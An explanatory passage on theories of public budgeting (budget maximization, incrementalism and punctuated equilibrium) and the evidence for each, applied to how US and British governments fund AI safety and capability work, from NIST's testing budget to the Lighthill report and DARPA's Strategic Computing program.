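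Britain's Next Steps reforms were a natural case for examining the model. From 1988, they moved much of the government's operational work out of ministries and into separate executive agencies. For *Bureaucrats, politicians and reform in Whitehall*, Marsh, Smith and Richards (2000) interviewed senior civil servants about the change and judged bureau-shaping a significant advance on budget maximization, but still a flawed explanation. Interviews can show how officials understood the reforms, but officials may be reluctant to admit that they reorganized a ministry to make their own jobs more pleasant.

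### Testing budget maximization

Niskanen's prediction is hard to test because nobody can directly observe how much a sponsor values an agency's output or the minimum cost of producing it. In 1968 he suggested comparing public agencies with private firms that do the same work. By 1975 he could cite several such comparisons. In one, public fire services cost 88 percent more per unit than private ones, and in another, public refuse collection cost 43 percent more. These comparisons suggest slack, but they don't show that the agencies produced too much. Niskanen acknowledged that he knew of no study that tested for excessive output and that he hadn't managed to design one.

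Niskanen's most direct test of monopoly power used agency mergers. If competition between agencies keeps budgets down, combining them into one department should raise spending. He examined six areas of federal spending, controlling for total federal spending and each area's previous share. Defense spending, for which he also controlled for the number of troops abroad, was about 34 percent higher after the Defense Department was created in 1949. Income support spending was about 25 percent higher after a similar merger. The effects in the other areas were not statistically distinguishable from zero.

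The defense result is weak evidence. The data begin in fiscal 1948, so the period before the merger is only a year or two long, and the Korean War began soon afterward. Niskanen also suggested that growing demand for a service may have led the government both to spend more on it and to create a department for it. His test couldn't separate that explanation from his own.

He also looked at 20 presidential elections from 1896 to 1972. A 10 percent rise in real federal spending per person over a four-year term was associated with a loss of about 0.8 percent in the governing party's vote. He took this as strong evidence that the government spent more than voters wanted. Even if he was right, the result can't show whether officials, legislators or presidents caused the excess.

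Thomas McGuire's 1981 survey used a different kind of evidence, the elasticity of demand for public services. An elasticity of 0.5 means that output rises by 1 percent only if the budget per unit falls by 2 percent, so expanding output would reduce the total budget. An agency that wants the largest budget should never operate where the elasticity is below one, because it could get more money by producing less. Conybeare reports that McGuire found 19 estimates in three studies, and only six were above one. In the other 13 cases, the agency was apparently producing too much to maximize its budget.

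McGuire suggested that the result might reflect the studies' focus on local government, where sponsors tend to know more about agencies and have more control over them than Congress does at the federal level. Conybeare thought that sponsors might be pressing relatively weak agencies to produce more than they wanted to. The estimates also have technical limits. For example, Thomas Borcherding and Robert Deacon had no data on output when they estimated demand in their 1972 study, which is among the best known of this kind. The survey is a serious problem for the claim that agencies generally get the largest possible budget, but less so for the claim that some federal agencies do.

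*The Budget-Minimizing Bureaucrat?* (Dolan, 2002) compared the public's spending preferences with those of the Senior Executive Service, the top career managers in the US government. The executives preferred less spending than the public did in most broad categories, including areas that their own departments handled. This is evidence against the view that officials always want government to grow.

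Officials' opinions about public spending are limited evidence of what they do at work. A health official may think the government should spend less on health and still ask for a larger budget for her own office, because her staff and superiors expect her to. A direct test of the theory would compare managers' confidential budget requests to their departments with what they believe the work requires.

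### The parts that survive

The evidence rules out the strong version of the theory, in which agencies dictate their budgets and always win the largest amount their sponsors would tolerate. Sponsors can bargain, set the rules and reject an agency's proposal, and officials often want things that a larger budget wouldn't give them.

Niskanen's claim that agencies have an information advantage holds up much better. An agency usually knows more than its sponsor about its own costs, its effort and the alternatives it rejected. Cornejo Rallo describes how researchers incorporated this claim into principal–agent theory, the study of what happens when one party hires another whose work it can't fully observe.

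In Chile, for example, the budget office limits how many people an agency employs and how much it spends on them. Agency heads can still move contract staff to higher pay grades. They can cover the raises for a while with money from vacant posts, but once they fill those posts, the agency needs a larger payroll budget. In 2020 Chile therefore required agencies to submit advance plans for raises and for any hiring above the previous year's headcount. These rules don't prove that Chilean officials maximize their budgets, since an agency head might grant a raise out of fairness or to keep a good employee. But the cost rises either way, and the agency head knows about it before the budget office does.

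Agencies are also likely to request more than the efficient budget, though this varies between them. Officials who value output have a reason to do so, as do officials who value slack. Sponsors know this and often cut requests by a rule of thumb, which gives agencies a further reason to pad them.

### Where AI budgets fit the model

In Niskanen's model, the sponsor knows what the output is worth but not what it costs. For large purchases of AI equipment, the sponsor may know more about the cost than the value. According to Gill, Bendor and his colleagues observed that a member of Congress can easily find out what a tank should cost but has to rely on experts to learn how much security it adds. Legislators can likewise compare prices for a data center's processors and electricity, but they can't easily judge how much better the Pentagon would work with $46 billion of AI computing infrastructure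 than with half as much. An agency in this position gains more by raising the sponsor's estimate of the value than by hiding the cost.

Outside suppliers also set many of the costs, so they have part of the information advantage. Miller and Moe compared a budget-seeking agency with a profit-seeking contractor that has no competitors. Using the numbers for the costly service, if the sponsor reveals its valuation, the agency supplies 20 units at 60 each. The contractor supplies 10 units at 80 each and keeps 300 of the 800 it is paid as profit. Competition between contractors would leave the sponsor better off, but a government benefits less from competition if it buys chips from one dominant manufacturer or can't easily move its data to another cloud company. An agency with a generous budget may also have little reason to bargain hard on its sponsor's behalf.

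AI testing offices fit the budget-maximizing model less well. They produce evaluations, technical standards and warnings. The sponsor may undervalue this work if it can't see the benefit, as when a warning prevents an accident. In the model, a lower valuation sharply reduces the agency's budget. Halving a from 100 to 50 for the costly service cuts the budget from 2,100 to 225, even though the agency still uses all its bargaining power.

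A test that exposes a dangerous flaw in an AI model also protects users in other countries, who don't vote for Congress or pay American taxes. Conybeare argued that a sponsor buys too little when some of the benefit goes to people it doesn't represent, which works against any tendency toward excessive budgets. A small testing office can also hide less slack, since legislators can count its staff and look up their salaries. Dunleavy's model suggests that even ambitious managers there would value expert work and access to policymakers more than a large organization.

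A large budget increase doesn't necessarily reflect an agency's bargaining power. For fiscal 2026, Congress gave NIST more than twice what the president had requested, largely through earmarks, even though NIST's managers couldn't make Congress an all-or-nothing offer.

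## How last year's budget sets this year's

For most government agencies, last year's budget plus a few percent is a good guess at this year's. In *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, Jones and Baumgartner (2005) estimate that the typical US federal program has grown about 4 percent a year since 1947. The theory of *incrementalism* starts from last year's budget, which plays no part in Niskanen's model, and makes few assumptions about what officials want.

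In 1959, the American political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that officials can describe a full comparison of all possible policies but can't carry it out, because it requires more calculation than people can manage. They therefore compare a few options close to what they already do. Aaron Wildavsky applied this idea to federal spending in *The Politics of the Budgetary Process* (1964), which nine publishers had turned down (Jones and McCaffery, *Aaron Wildavsky, Incrementalism, and Defense Budgeting*, 1994). Wildavsky recalled that the White House budget staff at first denied everything in the book, but conceded within four years that most of it was true, though regrettable.

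In Wildavsky's account, officials divide a budget into two parts. The *base* is the part everyone expects to continue, usually last year's sum, and officials accept it with little review. They argue over the *increment*, the yearly change on top of the base. They also expect each agency to get its *fair share*, meaning its base plus a reasonable part of any general increase or cut. These habits save work, and they avoid fights because an agency that accepts a modest increase this year can expect its rivals to do the same next year. Small changes are also easier to reverse if they prove mistaken. NIST's fiscal 2027 submission fits this description well, with a few paragraphs on the base and a job-by-job defense of the increase.

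White House files show the same habit. Bromiley and Crecine (1980), in *Budget Development in OMB*, studied the successive drafts, or "trial budgets", behind the president's budgets for fiscal 1946 to 1974. The files hold from about 80 to more than 250 drafts for each year. The first draft for a new year is in many respects the budget the president has just sent to Congress, which staff then adjust for new laws, prices and economic forecasts.

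### Two equations for a budget

In 1966 Wildavsky, Otto Davis and Michael Dempster turned this account into a pair of equations:

request this year = α × last year's appropriation + a random term

appropriation this year = β × this year's request + a random term

Here α is the usual markup, so an α of 1.10 means a request 10 percent above last year's appropriation. β is the fraction of the request that Congress usually grants. The random terms cover one-off events, such as a flood or a scandal. If α and β stay the same, each year's budget is α × β times the previous year's, apart from the random terms.

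The "request" is the figure in the president's budget, so α combines the agency's ambition with whatever the White House added or removed.

*Modelling the U.S. Federal Spending Process* (Dempster and Wildavsky, 1980) summarizes the results for 116 domestic agencies from fiscal 1947 to 1963. The equations tracked most of these budgets closely. Congress usually gave an agency somewhat less than it requested but more than it received the year before, which let legislators take credit for a cut while the agency got an increase. The most notable exceptions were the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and NASA.

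Some agencies based each request on their previous request instead of their previous appropriation, so a cut by Congress had little effect on what they asked for next. In other cases, Congress considered an agency's past requests and tried to counter them.

For many agencies, the rule also changed partway through the period. Many of these changes came soon after President Eisenhower took office in 1953, ending 20 years of Democratic administrations. The researchers examined documents on a sample of the changes and traced most of them to political, economic or social events. They concluded that budgets respond to such events only after enough pressure has built up to cause an abrupt change.

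They then let α and β vary with outside conditions, choosing from 18 variables that included unemployment, war and the size of the Democratic majority. They fitted this version to 53 agencies and used it to forecast appropriations for fiscal 1964 to 1968. It predicted how Congress would treat a given request well, but predicted the requests themselves poorly.

### Sharing out a cut

One reason for the poor forecasts was that the equations treated each agency separately, while the White House has to fit all requests into one total. A few people do this in a few weeks each autumn, so they need a quick rule that agencies will accept as fair. Dempster and Wildavsky proposed that each agency gets the same fraction of its request:

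approved request = agency's request × (target total / sum of all requests)

Suppose two agencies each had $100 million last year. One requests $120 million, the other requests $105 million, and the White House has $210 million to give. If each gets the same share of its request, 93.3 percent, the first receives $112 million and the second $98 million. The second agency loses money because it asked for less, even though the total grew by 5 percent, so this seemingly fair rule can reward agencies for inflating their requests.

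Dempster and Wildavsky also described the rule in words, as a cut in proportion to each agency's requested *increase*. Unlike the rule in their equation, this one protects every base, and it would give the two agencies $108 million and $102 million.

The proportional cut improved the model's forecasts, but only after the researchers exempted some agencies. For fiscal 1956 to 1968, the exempt group included the State, Justice and Treasury departments and the Veterans Administration. It also included two technology agencies, the Atomic Energy Commission, which Dempster and Wildavsky labeled "Cold War", and NASA, which they labeled "Space Race". They chose the exemptions by checking which grouping best fitted the actual budgets, so no one could have used the rule to predict which agencies would escape the cut. Still, both of the period's big government technology programs were exempt.

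### A small line next to a large one

Equal percentage growth preserves the ratio between two budgets but widens the dollar gap. Suppose a safety program has $10 million and a capability program has $1 billion. If both request 1.10 times last year's appropriation and Congress grants 96 percent of each request, both grow by 5.6 percent a year (1.10 × 0.96 = 1.056). After ten years, the safety program has about $17 million and the capability program about $1.72 billion. The ratio is still 100 to 1, but the gap has grown from $990 million to about $1.71 billion, even if no official prefers capability.

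The table compares this case with one in which safety grows by 30 percent a year and capability by 10 percent.

| Year | Safety, 5.6% growth | Capability, 5.6% growth | Safety, 30% growth | Capability, 10% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 million | $1.00 billion | $10 million | $1.00 billion |
| 10 | $17 million | $1.72 billion | $138 million | $2.59 billion |
| 20 | $30 million | $2.97 billion | $1.90 billion | $6.73 billion |
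| 28 | $46 million | $4.60 billion | $15.5 billion | $14.4 billion |

In the second case, the safety program catches up after about 28 years. For a starting ratio R, the number of years is

ln(R) / ln((1 + safety growth) / (1 + capability growth)).

With R = 100, that is ln(100) / ln(1.30/1.10), or 27.6 years. The dollar gap widens until year 21, even though the safety program is growing three times as fast, because until then 10 percent of the larger budget is more than 30 percent of the smaller one.

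If Congress grants 96 percent of each request, the safety program would have to request 35 percent more than it received the year before to grow by 30 percent a year. Such a request would be unusual under incremental budgeting, and the program would have to make one 28 years in a row.

At the same growth rates, safety spending within federal AI research would take 14 years to catch up if the ratio starts at 11 to 1, as in the broad count, and 27 years if it starts at 88 to 1, as in the narrow count. The formula also works for targets other than equal spending. For a target ratio of 10 to 1, replacing R with R/10 shortens the 28 years to 14.

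### Programs inside a steady total

The 1966 equations describe whole agencies. Natchez and Bupp (1973) objected in *Policy and Priority in the Budgetary Process* that much of the regularity the equations showed came from studying budgets at that level. An agency can get 5 percent more every year while its managers cut one program to fund another.

They tested this on the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the US nuclear weapons and reactor programs. Bupp had worked on the commission's staff and had access to its internal financial records. The commission had also sorted its budget by output fairly consistently since its creation, so they could follow 23 programs over 15 years and through successive stages of each year's budget. They adjusted the figures for program size and built an index of how each program fared against the others. They found that although the agency was stable, its programs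 grew and declined as their managers competed for money. They compared these managers to 19th-century capitalists and called them "policy entrepreneurs".

An agency's total budget would be steadier than its programs' budgets simply because increases in some programs offset cuts in others. If 23 programs of equal size each change by about 20 percent a year, independently of one another, the total changes by only about 4 percent (20 divided by the square root of 23). If the total is fixed, program budgets can still change as money moves between them. Stable agency budgets are therefore weak evidence that officials leave program budgets unchanged.

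Davis, Dempster and Wildavsky had allowed for "deviant" cases, in which the usual rules did not apply. Natchez and Bupp thought this made competition look like an exception. They wrote that "there is nothing simple or automatic about continuing," and considered competition normal even when the aim was only to keep a program's existing funding.

Natchez and Bupp studied only one agency, and it was unusual because nuclear technology changed quickly and the commission's purposes changed with it. An agency that pays pensions has fewer programs to shift money between. They also left out what Congress did to the budgets, so their index measures competition only within the executive branch. Neither limit justifies using agency totals as evidence about programs.

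### How an examiner picks a number

Incrementalism explains why officials start from last year's sum, but it explains much less about how they choose the change. Jones and Baumgartner consider this the theory's main weakness. The 1966 equations put all unexplained variation into the random terms, which implies that yearly changes form a bell curve around an average.

In John Padgett's serial-judgment model (1980), an official starts with last year's figure and decides, from the political and financial climate, whether it should go up or down. The official then considers options in that direction one at a time, beginning with the closest, and stops at the first acceptable one. *Bounded Rationality and Budgeting* (Ibrahim, 2016) describes the model as partly an outgrowth of Wildavsky's work, because it also assumes that officials have limited time and attention.

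The two approaches can have the same average but imply different budgets. Suppose an official considers increases of 2, 4, 6 percent and so on in turn, with a 50 percent chance of accepting each one. The average increase is 4 percent. Half of all increases are 2 percent, but about 1 in 1,000 is larger than 20 percent. A bell curve with the same average and spread would put the chance of such an increase below 1 in 100 million. Serial judgment produces many tiny changes and an occasional large one without any change in the procedure.

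Padgett tested the models on White House budget files for domestic programs under Eisenhower, Kennedy and Johnson, and serial judgment fitted the data better than the incremental rules. This is stronger evidence than a fit to agency totals because the files are closer to the decisions that the models describe. Under serial judgment, officials still start from the base, but Padgett's result counts against the idea that they apply a fixed percentage. The White House also has more influence in this model than in the 1966 equations, since a demand for restraint can make every examiner stop sooner.

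In *A Positive Model of Expenditure Growth*, Thompson, Hand and Dothan admire the work of Padgett and of John Crecine, who had built a similar model of city budgets. They say the combined approach explains program spending very accurately from last year's spending and revenue growth, but they object that it requires knowing the government's total spending for that year first. The models can divide up a total after the fact, but a forecaster who doesn't know the total can't use them to predict a program's budget.

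### Fit, forecasts and the size of an increment

A close fit is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because almost any theory predicts that a growing budget will resemble its own recent past. If a budget stays flat one year, grows by 20 percent the next, and repeats this pattern for 16 years, a rule that predicts 10 percent growth every year is wrong by 10 percentage points each time. The rule still accounts for about 95 percent of the variation in the budget's size over the period, so a researcher who looked only at that percentage would think it was excellent.

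Dempster and Wildavsky partly addressed this by comparing their later forecasts with simple alternatives, such as assuming that this year's appropriation would equal last year's or the request. Their model did better, and its advantage grew in forecasts for fiscal 1968 to 1972, so it contained some information beyond the upward trend. But the version that passed this test included outside political and economic conditions, so the result is weaker support for the two simple equations.

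Critics also asked how large a change could be before it stopped being incremental. Some researchers drew a line at a particular percentage. Dempster and Wildavsky rejected this in a 1979 article subtitled "there is no magic size for an increment". They considered budgeting incremental as long as the relationship between the agency and its sponsor stayed regular. By this standard, 10 percent growth every year is incremental, even though the agency's budget nearly doubles in seven years. A sudden drop from 10 percent growth to 2 percent would break the regular pattern, although 2 percent is the smaller increase.

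The reply makes sense, since a long run of modest increases can transform an agency, but it also makes the theory harder to refute. A program that grew by 40 percent a year would count as incremental if its growth was regular, and a researcher can explain any irregular year as a shift to a new rule. Jones and Baumgartner avoid the argument by comparing each change with the spread of changes across many programs. They find that budget changes don't follow the bell curve that pure incrementalism requires, and treat incrementalism as a special case of a broader theory.

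The premise that governments have limited ability to work out the best choice has held up better than the equations. De Palma, Myers and Papageorgiou (2022) still argue in *Imperfect Public Choice* that no model can capture incremental budgeting without that premise.

### Disagreement about the base

John Gist also objected in 1977 that the base itself can be in dispute. If officials don't agree on what should continue, they can't confine the argument to the increment.

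Wildavsky later came to a similar view. By *The New Politics of the Budgetary Process* (1988), he thought the agreement behind his first book had broken down. Jones and McCaffery report his observation that presidents had begun to treat their own previous proposal as the base, instead of the amount Congress had passed and they had signed. He wrote of agreement on the base that "when that consensus dissipates, so does incrementalism". He expected larger and faster changes to follow, and those changes to cause more disagreement.

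NIST's fiscal 2026 budget shows how badly the old equations can fail in such a setting. β was 2.2, or 1.4 without earmarks, instead of a little below 1. Yet the following year's budget documents again used the enacted sum as the base, rather than the president's low figure.

Disagreement can even strengthen the base for a while, because stopgap laws keep last year's figure in place when officials can't agree on anything else. In Wildavsky's original account, officials kept that figure because they agreed on it. The budget looks incremental while the stopgap lasts, but this gives little indication of what the eventual deal will contain.

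The base also depends on reliable revenue. In the early 1970s, Wildavsky and Naomi Caiden studied budgeting in poor countries, where finance ministries often didn't know how much money they would have. The ministries held funds back to stay solvent, and agencies had to keep defending their budgets during the year. Printed budgets were a poor guide to what the governments spent. Incrementalism therefore describes fairly rich governments with predictable income better than others.

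### New AI offices and established agencies

Incrementalism predicts that an AI office that starts small will stay small compared with older programs. It also predicts that money will move toward AI mostly within agencies, because a manager can shrink one program to expand another without reopening other agencies' shares of the budget.

If the theory is right, the first appropriation matters a great deal. At 5.6 percent growth, an extra $10 million in an office's first year adds up to about $129 million over its first ten years. But the first appropriation is also the hardest to predict. Dempster and Wildavsky noted that a new agency has no agreed fair share, and neither does an existing agency if opinion about its work changes quickly. Both conditions apply to AI testing, so a sponsor has no precedent for judging whether $10 million is low or $50 million is high.

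NIST's budget line for AI has so far grown much as the theory predicts. Its appropriation rose by 10 percent in fiscal 2026, though the request for fiscal 2027 was 30 percent above the 2026 appropriation. If Congress granted 96 percent of the request, the line would reach $70 million, a 25 percent increase. One increase of that size could be a one-off, but several in a row would mean the line no longer followed the ordinary pattern.

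AI's share of federal computing research has been nearly constant since fiscal 2024, but this is weak evidence that shares are stable, because the series is short and NIH's percentages appear to be fixed. The overall share also doesn't show whether money is moving within agencies, which would require project-level records like those of the Atomic Energy Commission.

Defense is a harder case for incrementalism. Wildavsky's early work left it out, and the 1966 equations used only domestic agencies. He later described military spending as alternating between feast and famine, while social spending rose fairly steadily. The Pentagon's $54.6 billion request for DAWG contradicts the prediction that new offices start small. If Congress provides most of that money, incrementalism will have failed to predict the largest item in the drone budget.

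The theory could therefore hold for safety offices but not for capability programs. The Atomic Energy Commission and NASA were spared the proportional cut while the United States was competing with the Soviet Union in their fields, and an administration that sees AI as a race with China may exempt capability programs in the same way. If capability spending grew by 20 percent a year and safety spending by the ordinary 5.6 percent, a 100-to-1 ratio of capability to safety spending would grow to about 360 to 1 in ten years.

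## Why budgets sometimes jump or collapse

From 1939 to 1950, Congress made only two minor changes to Social Security, the US pension program, although Presidents Roosevelt and Truman both pressed for reform and members introduced 54 bills in 1941 alone. Congress then passed a law that raised old-age benefits by 77 percent and covered far more people. Adjusted for inflation, the program's spending grew by 3 percent in fiscal 1950, 25 percent in fiscal 1951 and 37 percent in fiscal 1952. *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions* (Jones, Sulkin and Larsen, 2003) uses the case to illustrate a long period of little change followed by a jump, a pattern that fixed incremental rules don't produce.

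In their 1993 book *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*, the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones proposed an explanation for such patterns, which they called *punctuated equilibrium*. They took the term from a theory that species change little for long periods and then evolve quickly. In budgeting, a punctuation is a yearly change far larger than the usual small adjustments.

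### Scarce attention and resistance to change

A government can handle thousands of issues at once only by leaving most of them to specialists. The specialists on a program typically include the officials who run it, a few legislators and the interest groups it affects. They tend to share a view of what the program is for, which the theory calls a *policy image*, and they bargain over small changes. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) compares this arrangement to a thermostat, because the specialists counteract most disturbances.

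The president and Congress as a whole can deal with only a few issues at a time. When an issue reaches them, people who had left it to the specialists start to take part, often because they see it differently. For example, the specialists who ran US civilian nuclear power policy lost control of it as opponents replaced its image of economic progress with one of danger. Attention can also build, since a hearing attracts reporters and their stories prompt more hearings.

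Federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Crime was rising, but press coverage, public concern and congressional hearings had also increased at about the same time, while riots spread through American cities. Baumgartner and his coauthors say they can't identify which of the three kinds of attention was the main cause, because each increased the others. The three later diverged, and specialists again handled crime policy.

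Attention alone doesn't change a budget, because both chambers and the president still have to agree. The theory calls this resistance *friction*. More friction keeps budgets flat for longer and makes the eventual jumps larger. Suppose the need for a program grows by 3 percent a year, but opponents can block any increase until the need exceeds the budget by 20 percent. The budget stays flat for six years and rises by 23 percent in the seventh. If opponents can hold out until the gap reaches 50 percent, the budget stays flat for 13 years and then rises by 51 percent.

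A jump can last after attention fades, because the new laws and offices remain. The larger budget then becomes the base for the next round of small changes.

### Testing the shape of budget changes

No single program has enough yearly budgets to show how common jumps are, so researchers combine many programs. Baumgartner and colleagues used US federal budgets from fiscal 1947 to 2003, divided into 60 spending categories. They adjusted the records so that each category meant the same thing throughout, since moving a program between categories could otherwise look like a cut in one and a jump in the other. They measured budget authority instead of payments because payments can come years after the decision.

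For each category, the researchers calculated the percentage change in the inflation-adjusted sum from the previous year. They then pooled the changes from all categories and years and plotted how many fell into each range.

If many independent influences push budgets up and down, and officials respond to each in proportion, budget changes should roughly follow a normal curve, the familiar bell shape. The plot of actual changes had a much taller peak near zero, fewer moderate changes and many more extreme ones. Researchers describe budget changes as heavy-tailed because the extremes of such a plot are called its tails.

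*Kurtosis* is a single number that reflects how common and how large extreme budget changes are. To calculate it, a researcher measures how far each change is from the average, divides that distance by the standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread), raises the result to the fourth power and averages these values across all the changes. The fourth power gives extreme changes much more weight than small ones. A normal curve has a kurtosis of 3.

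If 98 of 100 programs have no change in their budgets, one grows by 50 percent and one shrinks by 50 percent, the kurtosis of the changes is 50. It would also be 50 if the two changes were only 5 percent, because kurtosis compares each change with the spread of the whole group. If five programs grew by 50 percent and five shrank by 50 percent, the kurtosis would fall to 10, although there would be five times as many jumps. A high value therefore means that a few changes are extreme compared with the rest, not that jumps are frequent or large in dollars.

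### Institutions ranked by friction

If friction causes jumps, processes with more friction should have higher kurtosis. Jones and colleagues tested this by ranking American institutions by how hard it is to act in them. They expected friction to be lowest in the stock market and to increase through elections, news coverage, congressional hearings, executive orders, statutes and budgets. Their data contained 305,486 observations.

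| Changes in | Kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Budget authority, fiscal 1947–2000 | 85.3 |
| Total budget outlays, 1800–1994 | 59.6 |
| House hearings, by topic | 29.3 |
| Senate hearings, by topic | 28.4 |
| Statutes, by topic | 23.8 |
| Stories in *Congressional Quarterly*, by topic | 23.5 |
| *New York Times* stories, by topic | 10.2 |
| Executive orders, by topic | 9.8 |
| Dow Jones share index, daily | 7.6 |
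| Presidential election votes | 5.9 |
| Senate election votes | 4.5 |
| House election votes | 3.7 |
| A normal curve, for comparison | 3 |

The broad ranking fits the theory. Kurtosis averages 72 for budgets, about 23 for the lawmaking and executive processes, and about 6 for markets, elections and general news. The order within those groups fits less well. For instance, statutes did not have a higher kurtosis than hearings, as the theory predicts they should, and the kurtosis of executive orders was far lower than predicted.

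The researchers had already removed changes of more than 1,000 percent, but they considered kurtosis too sensitive to extreme values to rely on alone, so they also fitted curves to the data and compared the lengths of the tails. On that measure, increases followed the predicted order, from news coverage through hearings and executive orders to statutes. The contrast between budgets and the other processes is therefore better established than any ranking of neighboring rows in the table.

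They also acknowledged that people copying one another could be a cause. A fashion for some type of program could produce the same heavy tails as friction, so researchers can't tell the two causes apart by the shape of the distribution.

A president's budget request is a proposal, so the Pentagon's 2027 request for autonomous weapons will lead to a sudden, large budget change (a "punctuation") only if Congress provides the money.

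### Other countries, and increases versus cuts

The pattern also appears outside the United States. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*, Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009) found that friction increased at later stages of policymaking in the United States, Belgium and Denmark. Another 2009 study, *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets*, compared budgets across types of political systems and levels of government. Its main result, according to Beyer, Breunig and Radojevic in *Punctuated Equilibrium Theory*, was that all the budgets were severely punctuated, to degrees that corresponded to how hard it was to reach decisions in each country.

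In most of the systems, increases were more punctuated than decreases. Fatke (2019), in *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods*, describes a possible reason. Urgency can spread quickly among officials who want to expand a program, while cuts involve more negotiation and more concessions to those who would lose. The American data also had a thinner tail for extreme cuts than for extreme increases.

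Percentages exaggerate the difference somewhat. A budget that doubles and then returns to its old level rises 100 percent but falls only 50 percent. Even so, the finding suggests sudden collapses should be rarer than sudden booms.

### Disputes over the measurements

The "law" in the title of the 2009 study is a power law. Under a power law, doubling the size of a change always reduces its frequency by the same factor. If changes of 20 percent are a quarter as common as changes of 10 percent, then changes of 200 percent are a quarter as common as changes of 100 percent. Under an exponential curve, the frequency might instead halve with every 10 percentage points, which would make changes of 200 percent about a thousandth as common as changes of 100 percent. The choice of curve therefore greatly affects how often the biggest jumps should be expected.

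A power law appears as a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, and researchers had taken such lines in budget data as evidence of one. Fatke warned that other heavy-tailed curves can look almost as straight. He reanalyzed 204 yearly changes in US spending, using data from Christian Breunig and Bryan Jones. He couldn't rule out a power law for total, domestic or defense spending, but three other curves fitted about equally well. Each tail contained only 48 to 69 observations, which is probably too few to distinguish between the curves. All four curves are heavy-tailed, so his result casts more doubt on the power law than on the claim that budgets jump.

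One criticism of kurtosis is that it depends too heavily on a few extreme values. In *Why We Should Use the Gini Coefficient to Assess Punctuated Equilibrium Theory*, Kaplaner and Steinebach drew 10,000 values from a heavy-tailed distribution and removed the most extreme ones one at a time. Kurtosis changed drastically after they removed just three. Many researchers now use L-kurtosis, which is less sensitive to extremes. But in samples of about 50 from a normal distribution, a simple rule based on L-kurtosis wrongly indicated punctuations nearly 15 percent of the time.

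Kaplaner and Steinebach prefer the Gini coefficient, which produced fewer false alarms in their simulations. Economists use it to measure income inequality, but here it measures how unequally change is distributed over time, so a high value means that most of the change happened in a few years. The choice between these two measures may matter little in practice. Workman and Thomas (2024), in *Measure Thrice, Punctuate Once*, applied both to spending by West Virginia's 55 counties, and the results had a correlation of 0.85. Switching measures moved a county only three or four places in the ranking on average.

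A third method did change the ranking, by 14 or 15 places on average. Fernández-i-Marín, Hurka and colleagues (2019) had proposed it in *Systemic Dynamics of Policy Change* to measure small adjustments and large jumps separately. Using data from 13 European countries, they found that in policy areas remote from the economy, economic crises made change more incremental and jumps less likely, but the jumps that did happen tended to be especially large. A single kurtosis figure could hide this combination of rarer but larger jumps.

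Federal and state grants also cause jumps in the West Virginia data, and these have little to do with local attention. Poor counties such as McDowell have so little money that most budget lines barely change until a grant arrives. Workman and Thomas had to drop one county's capital projects line, which had grown by 1.4 million percent in a year, before calculating L-kurtosis.

### Heavy tails without overreaction

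Bruce Desmarais pointed out in *Punctuated equilibrium or incrementalism in policymaking* (2019) that researchers usually can't measure the problems and demands officials respond to, so they assume these inputs follow a steady pattern. If the inputs vary more in some years than in others, heavy tails in the distribution of budget changes may not be evidence of disproportionate responses.

Suppose officials always respond in exact proportion to events. In nine years out of ten, their budget changes follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. In the tenth, a crisis raises the standard deviation to 20 points. Each year's changes have a kurtosis of 3, but the pooled changes have a kurtosis of about 25, even though nobody neglected a problem or overreacted to one. Pooling steady programs, such as pensions, with volatile ones, such as disaster relief, also raises the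 kurtosis.

Baumgartner and colleagues checked their result using dollar changes, logarithms, actual payments and agency budgets, and found heavy tails every time. These checks rule out some measurement artifacts, but they don't answer Desmarais's objection, because none of them measures the inputs. Derek Epp and Baumgartner later found that the instability of budgets depends partly on institutions' capacity, slow demographic trends and outside crises, so the pooled distribution probably combines several processes.

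Pooling also discards the order of budget changes. US housing assistance rose from $7.5 billion to $147 billion in 1974 and 1975, a dramatic punctuation. Medicare, the health program for older Americans, grew more slowly, from $19 billion in 1967 to almost $500 billion in 2014. The doubling of the National Institutes of Health budget after 1998 falls between these cases because it took five consecutive large increases. In federal data for 1947 to 2014, almost 65 percent of yearly changes belonged to runs of at least four years in which a budget mostly moved in one direction. Kurtosis was just as high within these runs as outside them, so steady trends and sudden jumps often occur in the same budget.

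Even a perfect measurement of the shape of the distribution of budget changes wouldn't let anyone predict which program will jump next. Baumgartner and his coauthors acknowledge that "we cannot foresee the timing or the outcomes of the punctuations". They expect some punctuation to be under way almost all the time, much as geologists can estimate how often large earthquakes happen without being able to predict when the next one will happen. They also concede that the theory has become vaguer as they have extended it. An analyst applying it to one program has to study how attention changed, and can usually tell only afterward which attention mattered.

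### British AI after the Lighthill report

Public funding for AI research has gone through at least two episodes often described as a boom followed by a collapse. In Britain, the Science Research Council, which funded university science, asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill to assess the field. He submitted his report in 1972, and the council published it the next year.

Lighthill divided AI into three kinds of work. He saw value in automating specific industrial tasks and in using computers to study the brain. He was much more critical of the work meant to connect the two, especially research on general-purpose robots. One of his main objections was the "combinatorial explosion", in which the number of possibilities a program must search grows rapidly as the problem gets larger. A method that worked in a small artificial setting could therefore be useless in a real one.

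The council then reduced its support. Robotics at the University of Edinburgh suffered most visibly, and only a few universities kept substantial AI groups. Histories of the episode tend to name the laboratories that lost money rather than the sums, so the percentage cut is hard to estimate. Large-scale public money returned in 1983 with the Alvey program, which planned to spend about £350 million on advanced computing over five years, with about £200 million from the government and the rest from industry. AI was only one of its subjects. A major motive for the program was a Japanese project, begun in 1982, to build a "fifth generation" of computers that could reason.

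The theory explains part of this. Lighthill, an outsider, described AI as a field that had failed to deliver rather than a promising young science, and funding fell after this view took hold. But the decision stayed inside a research council, and the BBC televised its debate about the report only after Lighthill had written it. The historian Jon Agar found that the council had also steered Lighthill early on, so his report may partly reflect doubts that its officials already held. National attention probably mattered more to the recovery than to the cut.

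### The Pentagon's Strategic Computing program

The same Japanese project helped start a boom in the United States. In October 1983, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, published a plan for its Strategic Computing program. DARPA proposed spending $50 million in fiscal 1984, $95 million in fiscal 1985 and $150 million in fiscal 1986, and expected to need about $600 million over five years. By 1993, it had spent roughly $1 billion on the program.

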